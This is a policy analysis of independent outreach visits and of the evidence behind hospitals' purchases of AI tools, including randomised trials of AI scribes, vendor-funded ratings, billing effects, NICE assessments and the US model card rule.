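Soumerai and Avorn estimated that a full-scale version of their 1983 programme would save two to three dollars for each dollar spent. Alosa cites the lower figure, which includes only savings to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It also cites a 1996 analysis of an Australian programme that saved five to six dollars in health spending for each dollar it cost.

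These ratios depend on how much prescribing changes. If a 14% reduction saves $2 for each $1 spent, and savings rise and fall in proportion to the reduction, then

savings per dollar = 2 × (reduction ÷ 14%)

A 7% reduction would only just cover the cost, and a smaller one would lose money unless patients' health also improved. Programmes can save more per dollar spent by focusing on heavy prescribers. In the American study, heavy prescribers changed their prescribing by the same proportion as other doctors, but they had been writing more of the unwanted prescriptions, so visiting them saved about three dollars for every dollar spent.

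The Portuguese figures show how little there may be to save on cheap drugs. Over about 18 months, the health service spent roughly €3,200 per 1,000 patients on the three types of drug, and a typical doctor had about 1,850 patients. If three visits had cut that spending by a tenth, the most the service could have paid for each visit without losing money would be

€3,200 × 1.85 × 0.10 ÷ 3 ≈ €200

That would have to cover the visitor's training, preparation and travel, the printed material and the doctor's time. The visits could still have been worthwhile if they had prevented stomach bleeding, but they could hardly have paid for themselves through lower drug spending.

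A drug company can justify a visit more easily because it recovers the cost from sales of its own product. American companies spent $5.6 billion on visits to prescribers in 2016, according to Alosa. The savings from an independent visit go to whoever pays for the drugs, and one American doctor's patients may have many different insurers, so each insurer would prefer the others to fund the visits. Avorn told Harvard Magazine that the method had spread slowly in the United States because "no one is in charge". The method has done better where one organisation employs the doctors and buys the drugs, as the Veterans Health Administration does.

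A service that relies on one public funder is easy to cut. Belgium's medicines agency nearly doubled its yearly spending on Farmaka's visits in 2009 and then ordered an evaluation, which could not show that the visits worked. The agency next ordered the large trial. The national services in Belgium and Australia have since lost their government funding. A gain of a few percentage points, spread over thousands of doctors, is hard to defend in a budget discussion. Few patients would notice if the visits stopped, and drug companies have no reason to object.

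### Visits about an AI tool

Hospital staff have received visits of this kind about an AI system. Barton, Maru and colleagues (2024), in *Academic Detailing as a Health Information Technology Implementation Method*, describe a tool in the emergency department of a Wisconsin teaching hospital. It uses patients' records to estimate which people aged 65 and over are likely to fall. When staff discharge a high-risk patient, they see an alert with the option to refer the patient to a fall-prevention clinic.

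Between August 2020 and June 2022, a member of the research team spoke for about ten minutes with each of 16 clinicians who had recently seen the alert. Ten were trainee doctors, and the rest were other clinicians such as physician assistants. The team member asked what they had thought when the alert appeared and how they had decided whether to refer the patient, and corrected any misunderstandings during the conversation.

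Clinicians had many misconceptions. Six thought the referral was only for patients who had come in because of a fall, although the tool was meant to predict future falls. Two confused the clinic with another one that treats fainting. Three expected a lot of paperwork until they saw that a referral took two clicks. The designers also learned of a timing problem from the visits. Some clinicians said the alert arrived after their last conversation with the patient, so they had to walk back to the room to make a referral.

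These findings are useful, and a vendor's training session might never have uncovered them. But the study did not measure whether clinicians referred more patients after a visit or whether fewer patients fell. Decentrialz's *Effectiveness of an Automated Falls-Risk Screening and Referral Tool* still listed a separate study of the tool itself as recruiting in February 2026.

The visitor was also not independent in the way a buyer needs, because the research team had built the tool and intended the visits partly to get people to use it. The visitor stressed the benefits of a referral before the team had shown that the tool produced them. An independent visitor would presumably have told clinicians how often the alert was right and how strong the evidence was that a referral prevents falls. University researchers are less likely than a salesperson to exaggerate, but these visits, like the training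 that device companies give surgeons, were not independent of the product's developer.

They also came after the hospital had adopted the tool, so they could help staff use it better or help its designers improve it, but could not influence the decision to install it.

### When the audience is a purchasing committee

An independent visitor trying to influence what a hospital, school district or city buys would have to arrive much earlier, because institutions buy rarely and find it hard to switch afterwards. The visitor would therefore need to know that a purchase was coming. Insurance records show which doctors prescribe a drug, but no comparable records show which institutions are about to buy AI. Public tenders announce some purchases, but institutions acquire many AI tools without one.

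Because there are few decisions, each visit could be more valuable. The Los Angeles schools had paid about $3 million for their chatbot when they shut it down. Suppose a visit, including the research behind it, costs $30,000 (an invented figure). It would pay for itself on average if it had a 1 in 100 chance of preventing such a loss. It would not be worth the money for a $5 pilot, however risky the product, so cheap tools would need something simpler, such as a published list of warnings.

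It would also be much harder to prove that the visits worked, because each committee makes only one choice. If 40% of hospitals would buy a poorly tested product and visits reduced this to 36%, the change would be about as large as the median for prescribing. A trial would need about 2,300 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is more than the number of practices in each group of the Belgian trial. If visits cut purchases from 40% to 30%, about 350 in each group would be enough. That might be possible with schools or city governments, but it would be a very large trial of hospitals.

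Committee members also have different concerns. A radiologist may want to know how many tumours the software misses, while a finance officer may want to know what happens to the price at renewal. One-to-one visits have had better results, which suggests seeing members separately, although those results come from doctors who each made their own decisions. If the others usually follow one member's preference, the visitor should certainly see that member, just as drug representatives seek out doctors whom their colleagues respect. However, private meetings during a formal competition could cause trouble. Losing bidders disputed the results of the NHS chest-scan purchase even without such meetings. A visitor could avoid some of this trouble by coming before bidding opens and giving every institution the same published material.

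That material would go out of date quickly. The three outside tests of Epic's new sepsis model came out about four years after its release, and for much of that time a visitor relying on published tests would have been describing the old version. If new material takes four to six months to prepare, as at Alosa, a vendor that updates its software every few months could always say that the visitor's evidence concerns an earlier version. Visitors could partly address this by dating each finding, naming the version tested, and teaching buyers to ask what has changed since.

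For many AI products, the visitor would have no independent study to present. Drug companies have to run trials before they can sell a new drug, so a visitor discussing a drug has trial results to interpret. A visitor who can say only that nobody has tested a product gives the committee a reason to do nothing, which is the kind of advice that failed in Belgium. The vendor, meanwhile, is offering to solve a problem the committee wants solved.

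Recommending something the committee can do would probably work better. The visitor could show a hospital how to run the software silently on its own past cases, help a school district write a contract that pays only after pupils use a working product, or supply the questions that city staff did not know to ask. This is closer to consulting than to presenting evidence, and it takes more than 20 minutes. But the advice stays useful longer, because a good test procedure can outlast several versions of the product.

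Existing organisations have only begun this work. Alosa offers to discuss the evidence on drug policies with health system leaders, but reports no results from those discussions. Academic detailing on AI would require several kinds of expert to work together, since a pharmacist who can explain a drug trial may know nothing about software contracts.

Buyers could fund the visits. A hospital or city that avoids a bad purchase keeps the savings, unlike a doctor who prescribes a cheaper drug, so it has a direct reason to pay. But advice about one product is useful to every institution considering it, and each would rather let another pay for the research. A joint subscription or a public agency that buys for many institutions could solve this. Vendors would no doubt pay too, but visits they funded would not be independent.

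Before anyone pays for a national service, a small trial could test whether visits change how institutions buy. Researchers could find school districts or hospitals that are planning a purchase, send visitors to a random half of them, and check the contracts later. They could count how many buyers tested the product on their own data before signing and how many secured a right to cancel. Visits might change these steps far more often than the final choice. If so, a trial with a few dozen institutions in each group could detect the effect.

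## AI scribes: trials and independent assessors in a fast-growing market

An independent adviser visiting a hospital to discuss AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes, could present evidence from several randomised trials published since late 2025. The results are fairly good, but most large American health systems had already started using scribes by the time the trials began to appear.

With the patient's consent, the doctor leaves a phone app running during the visit. Speech-recognition software transcribes the conversation, and a large language model condenses the transcript into a structured note. The doctor is supposed to check and correct the draft before signing it. Many scribes also suggest billing codes, which determine how much an insurer pays for the visit.

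### How quickly health systems bought scribes

Doctors badly wanted help with their notes. According to research cited in Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), they spend nearly two hours in the records system for each hour with patients, and one in five spends eight hours or more a week there outside working hours. In many organisations, doctors asked their managers for a scribe, and at Mass General Brigham about 90% of clinic-based primary care doctors did.

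The Peterson Health Technology Institute counted about 60 products in use by March 2025 and could recall no other health technology that had spread as fast without a government mandate. Investors put $800 million into scribe companies in 2024, up from $390 million in 2023, according to Axios' *3 takeaways from PHTI report on AI medical scribes* (2025). In a survey of large health systems cited in the institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), every respondent had adopted AI for clinical documentation.

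A health system can buy a scribe that most of its doctors do not use. HFMA's *Coding-aware ambient AI gains traction for revenue integrity and compliance* (2026) reports figures from KLAS Research, which rates health software. More than 80% of outpatient organisations had at least moderate adoption, but in nearly half of hospitals and health systems, no more than about 15% of clinicians used a scribe. Providence, a large health system in the western United States, offered one to all its physicians, and 15% used it regularly. Use can grow quickly once a tool is in place. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* describes one outpatient service where the share of consultations with a scribe rose from 2.7% to about 31% in 16 months.

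### What the first buyers had to go on

At first, the main evidence for AI scribes was that doctors liked them. "The doctors were immensely happy and that was enough of a strategy," one health system leader told the Peterson Health Technology Institute, adding that the financial return could be worked out later.

Many health systems ran pilots of AI scribes. Mass General Brigham started with 18 physicians, then tried two scribes with 800 clinicians, saw little difference between the products and kept both. In a six-week survey of 223 clinicians there, reported burnout fell by 40%. MultiCare, another health system, reported a fall of 63%. Surveys like these usually have no comparison group, and volunteers for a pilot are probably keener on the tool than their colleagues. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a larger study that also had no comparison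 group, found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days.

Vendors supplied much of the remaining evidence. Microsoft, which sells a scribe called DAX Copilot, reported that 62% of 879 clinicians were less likely to leave their organisation. DeepScribe built its own score for the accuracy of its notes, and its customer Ochsner Health relied on DeepScribe's analysis to judge the quality of Ochsner's documentation. Abridge set up a research group to study what scribes do. The Peterson institute wrote that such projects fill a gap left by the lack of independent evidence but raise questions about objectivity.

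Estimates of the time scribes save varied widely. In simulated visits, a scribe cut documentation time by 69%, according to *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*. But when Atrium Health, a North Carolina health system, compared 112 clinicians using Microsoft's DAX with 103 who did not, it found no significant difference in finances or in time spent in the records system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Does AI make clinicians more efficient?* That study came out in November 2024, so cautious buyers had a warning. Microsoft's salespeople could fairly reply that Atrium had used a version not built into the records system.

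Some buyers chose a scribe partly because they already did business with the seller. Several health systems that already used Microsoft's software chose its scribe, DAX, because it would be simpler to install. Hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model for a similar reason. Commure, whose referral payments STAT reported on, gives its scribe away to customers of its billing software.

### Who funds the ratings, and who owns the vendors

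KLAS interviews hospital staff about the products they use and publishes satisfaction scores, which high-scoring vendors like to advertise. Hospitals that take part get free or cheaper access to its research, while vendors pay for subscriptions and data. KLAS says a vendor cannot buy a better score, but a rating firm that depends on vendors' money has a reason not to upset too many of them.

Satisfaction scores are also a better guide to some products than to others. A doctor who was in the room can tell whether a scribe's note is right and knows whether the scribe makes the day less tiring. A school may be satisfied with a weapons scanner because nobody has found the knives it missed. Asking users is therefore a reasonable way to learn about a scribe's notes and the burden of writing them, but a poor way to measure time saved, which people often misjudge.

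Some health systems own part of the vendor they buy from. Abridge grew out of UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system that invested in the company and uses its scribe. Kaiser Permanente's venture fund also invested in Abridge before Kaiser announced in August 2024 that it would offer the product to doctors at its 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices.

A hospital that invested in a start-up may have bought its product because it saw the product early and liked it. Any gain on the shares would be small next to the trouble of annoying thousands of doctors with a bad tool. But a stake matters when another hospital asks for a reference. UPMC and Kaiser both gain if Abridge sells more, and the hospital asking may not know this because Open Payments leaves out hospitals' stakes. No one knows how often a stake has decided a purchase.

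### What the randomised trials found

The largest trial took place at UCLA Health, the hospital system of the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to DAX, a rival scribe called Nabla, or no scribe. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. The university's Department of Medicine was the main funder.

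Doctors with Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5% relative to doctors without a scribe, with a margin of error from 1.8% to 17.2%. Doctors with DAX cut theirs by 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* reports savings of 23 seconds per note for Nabla and 5 for DAX. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day would therefore save about eight minutes with Nabla. The two margins of error overlap, so the trial is only weak evidence that Nabla saves more time than DAX.

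These averages include every visit, and doctors used the scribes in only about a third of them. If Nabla made no difference to the other visits, the saving where doctors did use it would be

23 seconds ÷ 0.295 ≈ 78 seconds per visit

Doctors presumably picked the visits where they expected the scribe to help most, so using it for every visit would not necessarily save 78 seconds each time.

The second trial followed 66 practitioners using Abridge at UW Health in Wisconsin. It had a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone eventually gets the tool but at randomly assigned times, so those still waiting serve as the comparison group. Documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day with no loss of note quality, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Clinicians also felt less exhausted and less detached from other people.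 Their professional fulfilment rose slightly, but that could be due to chance.

| Study | Product | Design | Documentation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* | AI scribes in general | Acted-out visits | 69% less |
| Atrium Health, 2024 | DAX | Users compared with non-users | No significant difference in record-system use |
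| Lukac and colleagues | DAX | Randomised | 1.7% less (may be chance) |
| Lukac and colleagues | Nabla | Randomised | 9.5% less |
| UW Health | Abridge | Randomised start dates | About 22 minutes less per day |

A third randomised trial, in which clinicians switched between two scribes, also found less burnout and less time spent on notes, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*.

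Evidence from everyday use is closer to the UCLA result. The Peterson Health Technology Institute estimates that scribes save each physician about two hours a year, citing a study of more than 2.5 million uses. *Beyond human ears* describes what appears to be the same health system, where over 7,000 physicians used scribes for 14 months. If so, each physician used the scribe about 350 times on average and saved a little over 20 seconds each time.

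Both scribes seem to have reduced burnout at UCLA. Compared with the control group, doctors with DAX improved by 2.8 points and doctors with Nabla by 2.7 on a survey of burnout and working conditions scored from 10 to 50. On a separate 0-to-4 exhaustion scale, the improvements were 0.32 for DAX and 0.23 for Nabla, though the Nabla result could be due to chance.

DAX did at least as well as Nabla on these measures even though it saved hardly any time, so time savings probably don't explain why doctors felt better. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than trying to remember a conversation while listening to the patient. Doctors also knew who had been given a scribe, so those who got one may have reported feeling better because they were pleased to have it. Lukac and colleagues say the burnout findings need confirmation in larger trials.

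Doctors reported seeing clinically significant inaccuracies in the notes close to "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. They used the scribes in about 15,000 visits, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. That is reassuring, but two months of doctors' own reports could miss an error that harms someone a year later, such as a wrongly recorded allergy. Doctors also make mistakes when they write notes themselves, and the survey does not show whether the scribes made more.

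Results may differ elsewhere. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 review that included 13 studies of scribes, rated the evidence on time saved as low-certainty. It also calculated that a new study might find no effect on burnout. Most of the research concerned Abridge and DAX, so buyers of the dozens of other products still have little evidence about them.

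### Whether early buyers were right

The trials mostly support the claim that scribes make doctors' work less draining, but they do not consistently show large time savings. A scribe therefore seems to have been a good choice for health systems that wanted to reduce burnout, though any that hoped their doctors would finish much earlier were probably disappointed.

Buying AI scribes early was also less risky than buying the other AI products in this market early. Doctors check the notes, the product replaces few existing staff, and the Peterson institute describes the cost of switching as low. Waiting for the trials would have meant another year or two of doctors typing late into the evening. The early buyers were partly lucky, since they could not have known how the trials would turn out, but buying early was sensible because users could see most of the tool's failures.

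UCLA's trial shows that a buyer could gather its own evidence instead of waiting for others' or guessing. UCLA ran the trial before a system-wide roll-out of the chosen scribe planned for spring 2025, according to the trial registration reproduced by Syfrah. Few organisations can introduce software everywhere at once, so randomly choosing who gets it first costs little extra. A smaller health system could at least run its own staged pilot before choosing a scribe, as the health system described in *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* did.

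Other buyers had to wait longer for UCLA's results. The trial ended in January 2025, but the paper came out in late November, when thousands of facilities were already using scribes, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Eight days after publication, Nabla, the winning vendor, issued a press release titled *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025). Sellers are quick to spread independent evidence that favours them, and Nabla was entitled to do so, but buyers will probably hear about the trial more often from Nabla's representatives than from Microsoft's.

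### Higher bills

Vendors have increasingly sold scribes as a way to raise revenue. *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race*, a policy brief, quotes a July 2025 funding announcement in which the vendor Ambience Healthcare said its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". The brief suggests that basic transcription is becoming a cheap commodity, so companies compete on what happens to the note afterwards.

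The claim has some truth in it. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* used difference-in-differences to compare 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not. It measured their work in relative value units, which Medicare uses to set doctors' pay. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week than they otherwise would have, because they saw 0.8 more patients a week and billed slightly more per visit. Insurers did not reject a larger share of adopters' claims. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, but doctors chose for themselves whether to use the scribe.

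At about $32 a unit, which is roughly what Medicare pays, this comes to

1.81 × 52 × $32 ≈ $3,000 per physician per year

Advisory Board (2026) gives the same figure for a study at the University of California, San Francisco, apparently this one.

In its 2026 report, the Peterson Health Technology Institute wrote that one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year, four times the figure from the controlled study. The footnote cites a KLAS report about the vendor Suki, hosted on Suki's website. The figure may be accurate for that health system, but Suki is unlikely to have posted a disappointing result. A reader who skipped the footnote would take the figure for an independent finding.

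Higher billing may be legitimate. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* argues that doctors used to undercharge because they left things out of their notes, and in the Wisconsin trial, the accuracy of diagnostic codes improved. Trilliant found that at six health systems with scribes, the share of established patients' visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points from 2018 to 2024. However, its analysis had no comparison group, scribes were rare for most of that period, and the billing rules changed in 2021, so the rise is weak evidence of scribes' effect on billing.

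Caroline Pearson, executive director of the Peterson institute, said that investors, insurers and health systems all agree in private that scribes raise billing. Some insurers have responded by automatically lowering payments for expensive visits, which could also reduce payments to small rural practices that never bought a scribe. Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026) reports that the consultancy PwC expects the cost of treating a patient in an employer plan to rise by 9% in 2027, and that insurers rank AI coding tools among the main pressures. Insurers have an interest in blaming the tools. But if the extra revenue is real, patients and employers are paying for it even when the bills are accurate, and vendors don't have to mention that cost when selling to hospitals.

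### The Peterson institute as an assessor

The Peterson Center on Healthcare set up the institute in 2023 to give buyers independent assessments of health technology. The center is a charity funded by the foundation of the late financier Peter G. Peterson, so the institute's money doesn't come from vendors. The institute normally reviews the studies of a type of product, rates the health benefits and estimates the effect on spending. In its first such assessment, in March 2024, it concluded that most digital tools for managing diabetes brought small benefits and raised costs.

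In its March 2025 scribe report, by contrast, the institute did not rate any products, as Fierce Healthcare's *Early evaluation of AI scribes finds decreased burnout but limited financial ROI* points out. It gathered published studies and the experience of a panel of eight health systems, ten vendors and outside experts. The vendors included Abridge, Microsoft, Nabla and Suki. Several of the experts worked for investment firms, and one advised UPMC's investment arm. The institute took sole responsibility for the conclusions.

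Those conclusions have held up well. The report found emerging evidence that scribes reduced burnout, mixed results on time saved and no proven financial return. Later randomised trials found much the same on burnout and time. Having vendors on the panel evidently did not prevent an unfavourable finding on efficiency, though it may help explain why the report does not rate any product above another.

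It also came out quickly, about six months after the panel's launch and eight months before the UCLA trial. To move that fast, the institute had to rely on pilots and surveys, some of them run by the vendors on its panel.

There is little sign that the report changed what hospitals bought, and sales kept growing. It gave hospitals little to act on, since it neither advised against scribes nor helped buyers choose among 60 products. Its most practical suggestion was that health systems agree on common measures so that hospitals could compare results. *AI's rocky road in health care* (Owens, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the institute was still warning that buyers of medical AI cannot tell what works, because standards of evidence and monitoring are underdeveloped.

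### Early value assessment in England

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), England's public assessor, advises the NHS on which treatments and devices are worth paying for. NICE gets most of its budget from the government and also charges drug companies for appraising their products. In 2022 it introduced early value assessment, a quicker process for promising devices and software that lack the evidence for a full appraisal.

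University researchers review the published studies and anything the companies submit, and estimate whether the product could be worth its cost. A committee that includes clinicians and members of the public then decides whether the NHS can use the product while collecting more data, or should use it only in research. NICE also lists the evidence that is still missing, so vendors know what to test next. The process takes months, whereas a large trial usually takes years.

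In September 2023 NICE issued recommendations on AI that looks for signs of lung cancer in chest X-rays of patients referred by their family doctor. Researchers reviewing the evidence looked for studies that compared clinicians reading X-rays with and without the software, in the patients for whom the NHS would use it. They found none that met their criteria, so NICE called for more research. It said hospitals already using such software could continue only if a clinician also reviewed every X-ray and the hospital evaluated the results.

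The NHS was buying similar software at the time. Its chest-scan programme had started a few months earlier, and the networks that Ramsay and colleagues followed most closely signed their contracts in 2024, after the verdict. The programme did not directly conflict with the verdict, because it also covered other kinds of scan and other patients, and researchers were evaluating it. But the verdict did not stop the purchases. NICE's early guidance is only advice, whereas the NHS has to fund a drug that NICE recommends after a full appraisal.

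NICE does allow some AI products. In January 2025 it decided that the NHS could use four that help urgent care staff spot broken bones on X-rays, while hospitals gathered more evidence. The software seemed likely to catch some fractures that staff would otherwise miss, and a professional would still look at every image.

A verdict like this is more useful to a buyer than the Peterson report on scribes because it specifies the products and the terms for using them. But NICE, like the Peterson institute, mostly depends on other people's studies. When those studies don't exist, NICE can tell buyers so within months, but somebody still has to run the trial. Purchasing committees also may not read a published verdict, which is the problem that outreach visits were designed to solve.

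### What American vendors must disclose about their models

Since January 2025, federal rules have required vendors of government-certified records software to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool the software offers, such as a sepsis alert. Hospitals need certified software for certain Medicare programmes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what the information covers, including who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how it was tested, how well it performs and its known risks. Vendors also had to manage the risks of these tools.

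This was stronger than the voluntary form that city governments use, because the law fixed the list of topics. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the descriptions, known as model cards, to nutrition labels. But a vendor could still report its own test on its own data, and a scribe that only drafts notes may never have counted as a predictive tool.

On 26 October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, issued a final rule that will soon end the model card requirement. The rule drops 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). ONC had proposed dropping 34 and kept many of those, but not the model cards. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic,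 2026) reports expected savings of $1.55 billion for the whole rule, of which the model cards are only one part. ONC argues in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) that lighter requirements will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice.

More competition would help hospitals that are tied to one records vendor, but only if they can tell the new products apart. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication. Vendors can keep publishing the descriptions, and a hospital can still ask a vendor about the 31 items and require answers before signing the contract.
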